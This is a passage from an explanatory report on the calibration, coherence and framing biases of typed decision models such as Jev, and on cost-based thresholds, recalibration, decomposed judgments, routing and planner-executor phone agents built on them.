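| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

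The last column adds up to 0.042, so the stated confidence is off by about four percentage points on average.

Probabilities can be wrong even when the result is zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose the model gives 500 tickets a confidence of 0.8 and gets 400 of them right, so the gap is zero. If it gets 340 of the 400 English tickets right (85%) and 60 of the 100 Portuguese tickets right (60%), then 0.8 is too low for English and too high for Portuguese. If the company expands in Brazil and most of its tickets arrive in Portuguese, the error rate at this confidence will rise from 20% towards 40%, although the model hasn't changed. Pooling datasets hides differences in the same way, as it did in the University of Bonn's tests of Jev.

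Even a perfectly calibrated model will have a calibration error above zero on a finite sample, because of chance. If it gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8, the number correct will usually be a few more or less than 80, and the fraction correct will differ from 0.8 by about 0.03 on average. An error of 0.03 on a small test may therefore be due to chance alone.

### TypedBench

In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) calculate this noise floor for every result to account for chance. They keep the model's stated confidences, simulate right and wrong answers at those rates 200 times, and average the calibration errors. They then divide the model's actual calibration error by this average. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 1, though chance alone can raise its score to about 1.5.

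The benchmark also avoids public datasets, which a model may have seen in training. Seven programs generate new items, such as support tickets, suspicious e-mails and server logs, and compute the right answer from a rule stated in the question. The most revealing question is about ticket priority. A ticket starts at 0 if the customer only asks something, 1 if the customer wants something done, and 2 if the customer is blocked or money is at stake. It gains 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if the customer is gold or enterprise, up to a maximum of 4. A ticket from an angry enterprise customer who wants an e-mail address changed therefore gets a 3.

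The researchers tested Jev, two versions of the open encoder Laya, and three sizes of Kev, an open family built on Qwen3.5. They asked the priority question in several wordings that all state the same rule fairly.

| Model | Median accuracy | Range across wordings | Calibration error ÷ noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 | 87.4% | 70.8% to 94.6% | 2.2 |
| Kev, 9 billion parameters | 56.5% | 47.6% to 66.0% | 2.8 |
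| Kev, 4 billion | 44.6% | 38.2% to 52.8% | 2.8 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 28.2% | 23.6% to 35.8% | 2.7 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 38.3% | 34.7% to 41.2% | 1.3 |
| Laya, English version | 34.3% | 22.0% to 37.2% | 3.3 |

The typed-decisions version of Laya is the best-calibrated model here but one of the least useful. It barely beats the 34% that always answering with the most common priority would score, and its confidence is suitably low. Jev is far more accurate but less well calibrated. It is underconfident, so its answers are right more often than its probabilities imply. Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model read through its next-token probabilities, was much worse calibrated than any of them on this question, with a calibration error 25 times its noise floor.

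Almost every model had an error above the floor on almost every question, sometimes from overconfidence and sometimes from underconfidence. Jev was underconfident on tickets and phishing e-mails but overconfident when distinguishing kinds of attack on an AI assistant. A correction that works for one question can therefore make another worse. Jev's confidence was still good for ranking answers, and on all the ticket and phishing questions it separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as any other decision model's confidence did.

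The items come from templates, so they are tidier than real tickets. A small classifier trained on other items from the same programs got every question right, which shows that the questions are answerable but also that the text is quite regular.

### When underconfidence is expensive

Underconfidence can cost money when a program uses the whole distribution. Sharma and colleagues set a penalty of 2 points for each level by which a ticket's priority was too low and 1 point for each level too high. They compared choosing the most probable level with choosing the level that has the lowest expected penalty. The second policy is best if the probabilities are right.

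Suppose a model gives level 2 a probability of 0.6 and level 3 a probability of 0.4. Choosing level 2 has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and choosing level 3 has one of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the program moves the ticket up to level 3. But if the model is underconfident and level 2 is really right 90% of the time, level 2 has the lower expected penalty, 0.2 compared with 0.9 for level 3.

| Model | Cost per 10,000 tickets, most probable level | Cost per 10,000 tickets, lowest expected cost |
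|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1,080 | 2,300 |
| Kev, 9 billion | 4,780 | 7,960 |
| Kev, 4 billion | 8,980 | 5,000 |
| Kev, 0.8 billion | 13,580 | 9,860 |

For Jev, the theoretically better policy doubled the cost, because most of the tickets it moved were already at the right level. For the two smaller Kev models it saved a lot, since their top answers were so often wrong. (For Laya the difference could be due to chance.)

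The phishing test shows how badly unreliable probabilities can affect a program's decisions. Jev is right about 98% of the time when the program simply takes the more probable answer. But if a missed attack is as bad as 20 false alarms, the program should flag every e-mail with a probability of phishing above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Jev gives nearly all legitimate mail a probability somewhat above that, so this rule flagged 498 of 500 e-mails, about half of which were harmless.

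### Cases the model can't answer

A calibrated model should become less confident when evidence is missing. To test this, Sharma and colleagues deleted the line that gives the customer's tier. Two neighbouring priorities then fit each ticket equally well, so the best a model can do is put about half the probability on each. On average, Jev still put 0.89 on the priority it rated most likely, while the three Kev models put between 0.28 and 0.51 on theirs. Jev was therefore much too confident on these tickets, although it was too cautious on tickets it could answer.

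In another test, the researchers removed the right team from the list of options. Jev's average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.89, while the largest Kev model's fell from 0.91 to 0.43. When the list included "none of the above", Jev chose it for only 56% of these tickets, while the Kev models chose it for 93% to 98%. The test used only 54 tickets, but the gap between Jev and the Kev models is large. A threshold of 0.9 won't reliably catch requests of a kind the programmer didn't plan for.

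Jev's average probability of anger closely tracked the actual share of angry customers. When the researchers raised that share from 20% to 50% and then 80%, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.50 to 0.77. The average for Laya's English version rose only from 0.14 to 0.36, and it missed many of the additional angry customers.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with outcomes. Developers can also compare the probabilities with each other, which requires no labels. If a model gives 0.7 to "the customer wants a refund" and 0.6 to "the customer does not want a refund", at least one of the numbers must be wrong, because they should add up to 1.

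Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran such checks on 160 items. In 100 of them, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it had to decide whether a medical abstract supports a yes, a no, or no firm answer. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, and they explained this in every question. For each label $X$, they asked whether the label is $X$, whether it is not $X$, and whether it is one of the other two. They also asked one Choice question with all three labels. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, taking Qwen's answers from its next-token probabilities. The last two columns give the average size of the gap.

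| What the probability axioms require | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| "It is X" and "it is not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "It is X" and "it is Y or Z" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "It is X", "it is Y" and "it is Z" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "It is Y or Z" equals "it is Y" plus "it is Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "It is not X" equals "it is Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "It is X" equals the probability of X in the Choice question | 0.091 | 0.131 |

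Jev comes closer to satisfying the axioms than Qwen on every line, but it still doesn't satisfy them. Repeating a request changes Jev's answers slightly, which alone would produce a gap of about 0.013 on the first line, a fifth of the gap the researchers measured. Out of 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, Jev answered yes to both in 31, and Qwen answered no to both in 196. Part of Qwen's problem comes from how the researchers read its answer. When they asked it to write down its probabilities instead, its gap on the first line fell to 0.122.

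Most of Jev's error comes from probabilities that are too high. Since exactly one of three labels applies to each item, the probabilities of the three single-label statements should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. Across the three statements, that adds up to the 0.141 in the table. The three probabilities summed to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

The gaps were largest when Jev's probabilities were in the middle of the range. When its probability for "it is X" was between 0.3 and 0.7, the probabilities of the statement and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.142 on average. When that probability was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, the average difference was 0.018. A program that acts only on probabilities close to 0 or 1 will therefore be little affected.

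Code that combines answers can go wrong. Suppose one rule opens a refund case when "wants a refund" reaches 0.5, and another closes the ticket when "does not want a refund" reaches 0.5. Some tickets will trigger both rules. A manager might also plan staffing by asking three yes/no questions about each of 1,000 tickets, one per team, and adding up the probabilities. Given the excess Li and colleagues measured, the forecast would total about 1,140 tickets. Dividing each probability by the sum of the ticket's three restores the total to 1,000, but the rescaled numbers still differ from the Choice probabilities by 0.096 on average.

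### Why separate answers disagree

This incoherence arises because the model answers each question separately. It computes one number from the ticket and the text "the customer wants a refund", and another from the ticket and the text "the customer does not want a refund". Nothing in the computation makes the two numbers add up to 1. A softmax does that only for the probabilities within a single Choice question.

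Training on a proper scoring rule pushes both numbers towards the truth, where they would agree. But the errors that remain are separate. If the true probability is $p$ and the model returns $s = p + e_1$ for the statement and $n = (1-p) + e_2$ for its negation, then

$$s + n - 1 = e_1 + e_2$$

The left side is easy to compute without knowing $p$. If it is 0.2, at least one of the two answers is off by 0.1 or more. A result of zero is less informative, because the errors may cancel. A model that gave one third to every label and two thirds to every negation would pass every test in the table, even though its answers would contain no information about the input.

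Putting the questions into one request doesn't make the answers more consistent with each other. Li and colleagues sent all ten questions together, and Jev's answers changed by no more than they do when the same request is repeated. That fits TypeSafe AI's description of questions being answered in isolation. TypeSafe AI also warns in its documentation that separate answers may not fit together. NDM-Block would have the same weakness, because the proof that other questions don't affect an answer also means that answers can't be adjusted to agree with each other.

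If the possible answers exclude each other, a single Choice question avoids the problem. For an important yes/no question, a program can ask both the statement and its negation, average $s$ and $1 - n$, and send the ticket to a person if the two are far apart. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, this would cut Jev's average excess from 0.047 to about 0.020, but would require one more question.

### Yes and no with their descriptions swapped

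Rewording a question can also change the probabilities, even when the meaning stays the same. In TypedBench, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across fair wordings of the priority rule, more than any other decision model's in the test. Misleading wordings, such as one hinting that most tickets are routine, lowered it further. On phishing, Jev handled a plain negation, but its accuracy fell 23 points when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?"

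Another test checks whether a model relies on the names of the options or on their descriptions. A programmer can describe "yes" as "the customer asks for money back" and "no" as "the customer does not ask for money back", then swap the two descriptions. A model that relies on the descriptions will switch its answer to the other name, while one that relies on the names will keep its original answer.

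Rafe and Das, who also ran the study of Texas crash reports, did this in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. *Narrow Decision Models* cites their result and reports that the swap changed 50.5% of Jev's answers, compared with at most 6.5% for fine-tuned decision models. Nobody would write such a request on purpose, but programmers do put their policy in the descriptions, and the result suggests that Jev may follow the ordinary meaning of an option's name when the policy departs from it. A company that defines "urgent" in an unusual way would do better to choose a different name.

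The comparison also included conventional classifiers, and one of these, DeBERTa-v3-large, was the most accurate model on almost every labelled benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned this encoder separately for each task. Its question is fixed during training, so there is no wording to get wrong. A company with enough labelled examples of one unchanging question should probably start with a fine-tuned classifier like this.

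### Anchors, frames and the order of options

Imperatrice and colleagues tested whether Jev shares biases that psychologists have found in people. They collected 41,500 responses, many of them to classic experiments and edited versions of them.

One experiment asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter on a scale from 3 to 9 months, and mentioned the sum of two dice before the facts of the case. Jev's average sentence was 6.34 months when the dice showed 2 and 6.81 months when they showed 12. Legal professionals in the original study were affected much more. Their sentences differed by 2.5 months between sums of 3 and 9, while Jev's differed by 0.3. Still, the dice should have had no effect, and real requests contain plenty of irrelevant numbers.

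In other experiments, the chosen answer stayed the same while the probabilities changed. Given a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result, Jev almost always chose the certain outcome, whether the outcomes were described as gains or as losses. But in the classic version, describing them as losses raised the probability of the gamble by 34 points on average, and Jev's confidence fell from about 0.9 to between 0.16 and 0.25. In the edited version, the same change lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points. Jev also never chose to invest more in a project because money had already been spent on it, though the earlier spending raised the probability of investing from 1% or less to between 6% and 9%.

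These shifts don't matter to a program that reads only the `choice` field, but if a program uses a probability threshold to decide which cases a person sees, a small change in how someone tells the story can change that decision.

The order of the options sometimes changed the answer itself. In one task, Jev had to choose between eliminating one risk and reducing total harm by a larger amount. It chose the larger reduction in 99.6% of responses when that option came second, and in 65.6% when it came first. In the Bonn tests, rearranging the options on exam questions did not affect Jev's accuracy, so order may matter mainly when the model rates two options about equally.

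The clearest failure breaks another rule of probability, that two things together can't be more likely than either alone. Jev had to choose whether it is more probable that a person has a certain job or that the person has the job and also belongs to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the famous version of this problem and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited version. Across 30 other scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. Jev may have learned the famous problem rather than the rule behind it, though the experiment can't prove that.

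A test for discrimination was more reassuring. Jev recommended an opening price for a car buyer, and the researchers varied only the buyer's name and, in half of the requests, the buyer's stated ethnicity and gender. The possible prices spanned $2,145. The only difference between ethnic groups that chance couldn't easily explain was $12.30, in favour of Black customers over white ones. The test used one scenario and one set of facts about the buyer, so it doesn't rule out larger differences elsewhere.

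### Tuning a threshold on labelled cases

If a model's probabilities are inaccurate, a company can move the threshold instead of correcting them. Husain and Saha show how to do this in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026), using 100 logs from an AI agent that helps people rent apartments. People had labelled each log as a pass or a failure, such as a booking that didn't go through. Six decision models gave each log a probability of failure: Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1 and d1-ultra, Cloudflare's Clef Flash, and OpenAI's Decisions API.

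Programmers often use a threshold of 0.5 without checking it. Husain and Saha give the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and every pass at 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would miss every failure, even though a threshold of 0.3 would classify every case correctly.

They tuned the thresholds for the highest F1 score, using five-fold cross-validation. They divided the logs into five groups, chose the threshold on four and measured the result on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group once. For an automatic alarm, they also wanted at least 80% of the flagged logs to be real failures and at least 80% of the failures to be flagged.

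Only Decider, d1-ultra and OpenAI's service could reach both minimums at some threshold. Of these, OpenAI's service separated failures from passes best. Tuning helped d1 and Clef Flash more than it helped these three, but not enough to reach both minimums. Changing the threshold only moves the cutoff, so it can't separate failures from passes that have the same scores. Each test group has only 20 of the 100 logs, so the ranking of the models could easily change on a larger set.

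### Recalibration

Tuning the threshold improves the decision but doesn't make the score an accurate probability. In the example with scores of 0.40 and 0.10, a log that scores 0.40 is certain to be a failure, so a program that multiplied 0.40 by the cost of a failure would underestimate the expected cost. Husain and Saha therefore treat calibration as a separate step for programs that use the score as an estimate of confidence.

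Recalibration fits a curve from the stated probability to the true frequency on labelled cases. For a yes/no question, a common choice is

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and $p'$ the corrected one. The constant $a$ makes the probabilities more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is below 1, while $b$ moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. The formula needs only the returned probability, so it also works with a hosted model.

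On TypedBench's phishing question, the best temperature for Jev was 0.21. Correcting the probabilities with it has the same effect as raising the flagging threshold from 0.048 to about 0.35 on Jev's original scale, which would probably keep much of the harmless mail from being flagged. The exact figure is uncertain because Jev makes so few mistakes on this question that the fit depends on a handful of e-mails. On ticket priority the best temperature was 0.66, so a company would need a separate correction for each question.

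Recalibration can correct a consistent bias, as it did with Jev's answers about the Texas crash reports. But it adjusts all tickets with the same score by the same amount, so it can't separate the English tickets from the Portuguese ones in the earlier example. It can also make an error larger. Jev's 0.89 on tickets with the tier missing should have been about 0.5, and the temperature that fits ordinary tickets would raise it to roughly 0.96.

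### Services said to return only 0 or 1

None of these corrections would work if a service returned only 0 or 1. According to *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison reported on 11 November 2026 that Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API return only those two values for yes/no questions, while Google's new model returned values such as 0.92 and 0.05.

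Measurements of Jev contradict this. All 4,320 yes/no answers that Li and colleagues collected in September lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and Jevals recorded values such as 0.07, 0.23 and 0.89. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) also described the answer in September as a number between 0 and 1.

The evidence on OpenAI's service is less direct. In an example from *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026), the service returns 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals, which is a sensible probability for an easy question. Husain and Saha searched a range of suitable values for the best threshold for the same service, which would make little sense if every score were 0 or 1. Most likely, the questions behind the report were easy, or the report described the meaning of the two ends of the scale too loosely.

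Google's model gives graded values, but that doesn't show whether it is better calibrated. Choi and Yu call its decisions calibrated, which would mean that about 92% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.92 are right. Two answers about one video are too few to show that.

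## Building a program out of many small decisions

The refund program uses its model to answer one question per ticket, but many judgments that people want to automate involve several considerations. TypeSafe AI recommends splitting such a judgment into narrow questions and combining the answers in code. A knowledgeable person with the right information should be able to answer each question in a few seconds.

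### Scoring a start-up pitch

TypeSafe AI's own example is a start-up pitch. Instead of asking the model to rate the pitch, the program asks separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation (how far the product differs from its rivals). Say each question is a Score from 0 to 4, and an investor gives market size a weight of 0.5, feasibility 0.3 and differentiation 0.2. The total is then

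$$T = 0.5\,m + 0.3\,f + 0.2\,d$$

Here are two imaginary pitches, first with these weights and then with the weights for market size and feasibility swapped:

| Pitch | Market size | Feasibility | Differentiation | Total, original weights | Total, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.53 | 2.19 |
| Invoicing software | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.36 | 2.68 |

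The drones rank first until the investor decides that feasibility matters more. That decision doesn't change the model's answers, so the program can rank a thousand old pitches again from stored scores without sending any new requests. If the program asked one broad question instead, the investor would have to reword it and send every pitch again, and the new wording might change the answers in unintended ways.

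A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for a very low score on another. A pitch with 4 for market size, 0 for feasibility and 4 for differentiation gets 2.80 under the original weights and beats both other pitches, although nobody can build the product. Code can prevent this with a separate rule, such as rejecting every pitch that scores below 1 on feasibility.

Some organisations already have a written rule for combining the answers. Softplan's researchers, in *Narrow Decision Models*, use one to work out how urgent a court document is. Under their rubric, an appeal is at level 2 if there is no injunction (a court order) against the institution and no sanction such as a fine. An injunction raises the level to at least 3. The code applies the rubric $R$ to whole distributions rather than to the most probable answers:

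$$P(u = k) = \sum_{R(x,\,y,\,z,\,d)\,=\,k} p(x)\,p(y)\,p(z)$$

Here $u$ is the urgency, $x$ the type of document, $y$ whether there is an injunction, $z$ whether there is a sanction, and $d$ the deadline. The sum covers every combination to which the rubric assigns level $k$. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 to a document being an appeal without a sanction, and 0.4 to there being an injunction. A program that used only the most probable answers would treat the document as having no injunction and return level 2 as if that were certain. The sum gives level 2 a probability of 0.6 and higher levels a combined probability of 0.4, which is high enough to justify having someone check the document.

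When a judgment is split into separate questions, the answers may be inconsistent, as Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation often are. Some questions also make sense only given an earlier answer. For these, Softplan's researchers suggest writing the earlier answer into the state of the later request, so that a reviewer can see the dependency.

### When splitting helps

Narrowing seems to help most when it also cuts down what the model has to read. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a paper on a small decision model, tested several systems with questions about a map. Every system that could do the task at all was nearly perfect when given only the relevant part of the map, and did worse when given the whole map.

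Splitting a task into small decisions can't replace computation, though. The small model correctly answered 57.4% of 1,500 questions that required searching the map, compared with more than 77% of every other kind. A conventional search algorithm can find a shortest path exactly, so that step belongs in the surrounding code.

Splitting the question without narrowing the state may not improve accuracy. *To Jev or Not to Jev* compared judging AI-written replies with a single Choice and with a checklist of smaller questions that a language model wrote for each prompt. Jev's average accuracy was 83.8% with the Choice and 82.4% with the checklist. The checklist does let a reviewer see which criterion a reply failed.

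### Deriving a threshold from costs

However a program arrives at its probability, it has to decide when to act on it. The refund program's threshold of 0.9 makes sense if a wrong refund is nine times as costly as a missed one. Let $a$ be the cost of acting wrongly, $b$ the cost of failing to act when the program should have, and $p$ the probability that acting is right. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,a$, and not acting has one of $p\,b$. Acting is cheaper when

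$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a wrong refund costs 90, including the work of reversing it, and a missed request costs 10, the threshold is 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9. At exactly 0.9, both options have an expected cost of 9. If missed requests start driving customers away and their cost rises to 30, the threshold falls to 0.75.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the costs, which can differ from ticket to ticket. A wrong refund of 5 dollars does less harm than one of 50, so code can compute a lower threshold for the smaller one. But the formula is safe only with probabilities that someone has checked on labelled cases, as the many false alarms in the phishing test showed.

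### Asking a slower model or a person

Now suppose the program can also pass a ticket to a member of staff, at a cost of 3, and that staff always decide correctly. It should do this whenever 3 is less than the expected cost of both automatic options. With the costs of 90 and 10, the cheapest option depends on the probability as follows:

| Probability that the customer wants a refund | Cheapest option |
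|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Don't refund |
| 0.30 to 0.967 | Ask a person |
| Above 0.967 | Refund |

The ticket with a probability of 0.93 would now go to a person, because acting on it has an expected cost of 0.07 × 90 = 6.3. If a person's time costs 9 or more, the middle band disappears and the program decides every ticket itself, using a threshold of 0.9.

A slower language model can handle some of the uncertain tickets instead of staff. Suppose it costs 0.1 to run on each uncertain ticket and settles 80% of them, with mistakes costing an average of 0.5 per settled ticket. Staff handle the other 20% at a cost of 3 each. The average cost of an uncertain ticket then falls from 3 to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1.

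*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies this policy of accepting confident answers and escalating the rest when the task is judging AI output. Jev alone was right on 88.3% of 5,172 judgments, and six open decision models came within sampling error of it. Spring (2026), the developer of a Java framework, notes in a summary of the study that Jev came within three points of a leading chat model when the input contained everything needed for the decision. It fell behind on mathematics, code and logic. A program can often recognise such cases from their subject and send them straight to the slower model, without relying on Jev's confidence.

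*Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* (Kerner, 2026) describes a pipeline that the start-up Southbridge AI used to match donors across campaign finance records in Ohio. Jev made most of the decisions, and a second model reviewed uncertain ones. The company reported that model costs were 99.56% lower than with a frontier model, though this figure does not measure accuracy.

An assistant that operates a phone, described in *Coati* (2026), lets its users choose how much it relies on a fast model instead of a slower reasoning model. In the strictest mode, the fast model may act only on steps towards a known goal, and only when its confidence is at least 0.8. The slower model handles everything else. Before the assistant taps a button such as "pay" or "submit", it also uses the fast model to check whether the screen shows every value the task requires, and escalates if something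 is missing. Wrong steps at these buttons do the most harm. A task contains few such buttons, so the check adds only about one call per task.

### How errors accumulate

Each additional question is another chance for error. Suppose a program needs three answers about each ticket, and each answer is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right on 0.95³, or 85.7%, of tickets. The worst case is 85%, when no two errors fall on the same ticket and 15% of tickets therefore have an error. The best case is 95%, when the errors all fall on the same tickets.

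| Number of questions | All right, worst case | All right, independent errors | All right, errors on the same tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 85.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 35.8% | 95% |

Errors about one ticket tend to occur together because all the questions share the same state. If a message is sarcastic or breaks off halfway, the model may misread it on every question. Isolating the questions doesn't prevent this, because the same parameters still process the same confusing text. Softplan's researchers account for this in their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios instead of single decisions.

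In models that don't isolate questions, one question can affect the answer to another. For this reason, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* sends each question separately in its main experiments.

To see what multiplication gets wrong, suppose that 90% of tickets are clear and 10% are confusing. Each answer is right 99% of the time on clear tickets and 59% of the time on confusing ones, which still makes 95% overall. Errors are independent within each group. All three answers are then right on

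$$0.9 \times 0.99^3 + 0.1 \times 0.59^3 = 0.894$$

or 89.4% of tickets. Multiplying the overall rates gives 85.7%, which is too pessimistic.

Multiplying is too optimistic when a program uses one question as a safeguard for another. Suppose it issues a refund only if the model answers yes both to "Is the customer asking for a refund?" and to "Does the customer complain about a duplicate payment?" The programmer might expect both answers to be wrong on 0.05², or 0.25%, of tickets. In this example, both are wrong on

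$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 = 0.0169$$

or 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. A look at the payment records is a much better safeguard than a second question about the same message, because a confusing message can't affect it.

Multiplication also fails when the facts are correlated, and the urgency formula has this weakness. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to an injunction and 0.4 to a sanction. An appeal is at level 2 only if there is neither, and the formula puts the probability of neither at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If courts always impose the two together, the correct probability is 0.6.

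### Routing through an organisation chart

Errors accumulate differently when each decision determines the next question. *Narrow Decision Models* describes routing a court document by walking down an organisation chart. At each unit, the model answers a Choice among the sub-units and "none of these". At the top, "none of these" means the document doesn't concern the institution, while lower down it means the document belongs to the current unit but to none of its sub-units. Where a fixed rule is enough, such as one based on court district, ordinary code picks the branch.

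The simplest way through the chart is greedy search, which always follows the most probable option. Suppose a support ticket gets a probability of 0.55 for billing and 0.40 for technical. The most probable team within billing is refunds, at 0.40, and within technical it is payment integrations, at 0.90. Greedy search goes to billing and then to refunds, a path with probability 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22. It never evaluates the path to payment integrations, which is more probable at 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

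Beam search avoids this by keeping the best few partial paths at every level. With a width of two, it would follow both branches here and choose payment integrations. Exhaustive search scores every path. The textbook chapter *Beam Search* calls that impractical for generating text because the number of possible sequences is enormous, but an organisation chart of 30 units has few enough paths to score them all. The program can send the Choices for all the units in one request.

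In Softplan's tests, however, the more thorough searches didn't help. The researchers used 165 documents and four fictitious organisation charts that were not in their model's training data. Greedy search found the right unit for 37.6% of the documents, and both beam and exhaustive search for 35.2%. The difference is only four documents, too few to show that greedy search is better. Matching the words in a document to the unit descriptions was right for 15.2%. All these results are far too low for routing without human review.

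The "none of these" option may explain why searching more widely gained nothing. When beam search enters a wrong branch, it relies on the model to assign "none of these" a high probability. But when "none of these" was the right answer, the model gave it a probability of at least 0.5 in only 25% of cases. A wrong branch can therefore score well, and a search that follows more branches is more likely to include one. The model's separate adequacy score flagged 66% of the cases where nothing fit, but it also wrongly flagged 29% of the other cases, compared with 2.5% for "none of these".

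If errors are independent, the model has to be right about 97.4% of the time at each of four levels for 90% of documents to reach the right unit. Multiplying probabilities also favours short paths. With a probability of 0.9 at every step, a two-step path scores 0.81 and a four-step path scores 0.66. According to *Narrow Decision Models*, TypeSafe AI's documentation describes ranking paths by the geometric mean instead, which is 0.9 in both cases. This makes long and short paths comparable, but the geometric mean isn't the probability that the final unit is right, so a program shouldn't compare it with a cost-based threshold.

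### A planner and a fast executor

A program that operates a phone may need a dozen or more steps for one task, and Jev did poorly in text games where it had to choose every step by itself. *Jev-Mobile* (Zhang, 2026) gives Jev a narrower role. Qwen3.8-Max, a language model that can read images, looks at the task and the screen, then sets a short-term goal, such as creating a calendar event, and supplies any text to type. Jev then carries out the steps towards that goal.

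At each step, the code reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and fields on the screen, and lists the available actions. Jev picks one action in a single Choice, and the code performs it and builds a new list from the updated screen. The options also include DONE and BLOCKED, which return control to the planner.

Zhang compared the system with two others on AndroidWorld, a public set of phone tasks. Qwen3.8-Max decided every step in both, but in one of them, SeeAct-V, a smaller model located the target on the screen.

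| System | Tasks completed | Average time per completed task | Average model cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max at every step | 84% | 197 seconds | $0.274 |
| SeeAct-V | 78% | 163 seconds | $0.193 |
| Jev-Mobile | 79% | 133 seconds | $0.073 |

Jev-Mobile was about a third faster than Qwen3.8-Max alone and cost about a quarter as much, but it completed fewer tasks. The times and costs exclude failed attempts, so a system that fails on the longest tasks looks faster than it is. Jev-Mobile also can't tap an icon missing from the accessibility tree. The comparison doesn't isolate Jev's contribution, because the savings may come from calling the planner less often, regardless of which model carries out the steps.

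Experiments on ScopeAct, a later version of Zhang's system, help to separate these effects. ScopeAct uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the decision model. Its planner also takes over when the decision model gets stuck, and reviews the result at the end. The table shows the results of changing one part at a time, with a generous limit on the number of actions.

| Change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 96.3% |
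| The larger GPT-6.1 Sol carries out the steps instead of Luna | 96.8% |
| An ordinary language model with 9 billion parameters carries out the steps | 89.9% |
| Sol chooses every action, with no short-term goals | 79.9% |
| No final review | 74.4% |
| No help when the decision model gets stuck | 60.3% |
| No planner at all | 16.7% |

Using Sol to carry out the steps raised the score by half a percentage point and made that part of the work 22 times as expensive. Removing any of the planner's functions lowered the score by much more. The division of labour therefore mattered more than the choice of decision model, although a weak model did reduce accuracy somewhat. Under the benchmark's official limit on actions, ScopeAct completed 81.0% of tasks, but the version with the 9-billion-parameter model completed only 57.8% because that model took more steps and rarely requested help.

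### What people have built

Programmers began trying such designs as soon as Jev was available. *Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) found 2,170 public projects using Jev on the code-sharing site GitHub by 22 September 2026, a week after the release. Of these, 1,865 were new and 305 were existing projects that had added Jev. The researchers had AI agents read each project's code or documentation and record what it used Jev for.

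The most common purpose, found in 77% of projects, was to judge an attribute of something, such as the topic of a message. Scoring or ranking appeared in 52%, and choosing an action in 31%. About 70% of the projects where the agents could identify a purpose had more than one. Choice questions appeared in 81.0% of projects, yes/no questions in 72.2% and Scores in 45.4%. More than a third of projects used all three.

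Projects for routing and automation and for operating websites or apps made up about a fifth of all projects but had 63% of the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Users star a whole project, so some of those stars may have nothing to do with Jev. The study also covers only public code from the first week, so it shows what people tried rather than what they kept using.

Support in established software followed within weeks. Kerner reports that by mid-October the data companies Databricks, Snowflake and MotherDuck had announced ways to call a decision model from SQL, the standard language for database queries. Volunteers had written extensions for the databases DuckDB and Postgres. An upcoming release for Airflow, which runs scheduled data jobs, can hold back rows for human review when the model's confidence is low. It can also use a model to identify why a job failed, then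 retry the job after a network error but not after a missing permission.

Pavan Pothukuchi of Snowflake recommends plain SQL wherever a rule is enough, a decision model for judgments about many rows, and a larger model only for hard cases. In MotherDuck's own test, Jev sorted 100,000 news articles into four topics in 40 seconds for 50 cents, with 89% accuracy. An OpenAI model took almost 32 minutes and cost $37.58, with 88% accuracy. The analyst Stephanie Walter says such comparisons should also include rules and conventional classifiers, which may do the same job without a large language model.

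Spring AI 2.1 gives Java programmers a common interface to decision models. Vitale (2026), who designed it, says in *Typed Probabilistic Decisions in Java with Decision Models and Spring AI* that it works with Jev, OpenAI's service and models that run on the programmer's own computer. In Spring's example, a customer writes that one side of a new pair of headphones doesn't work and asks for a refund. One call covers whether there is a defect, what the message is about and how satisfied the customer is. The example code reads the answer about the defect with `isYes()`, which reduces it to true or false. A program that pays out money should instead read the probability and compare it with a threshold based on its own costs.

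## What typed outputs guarantee and what they do not

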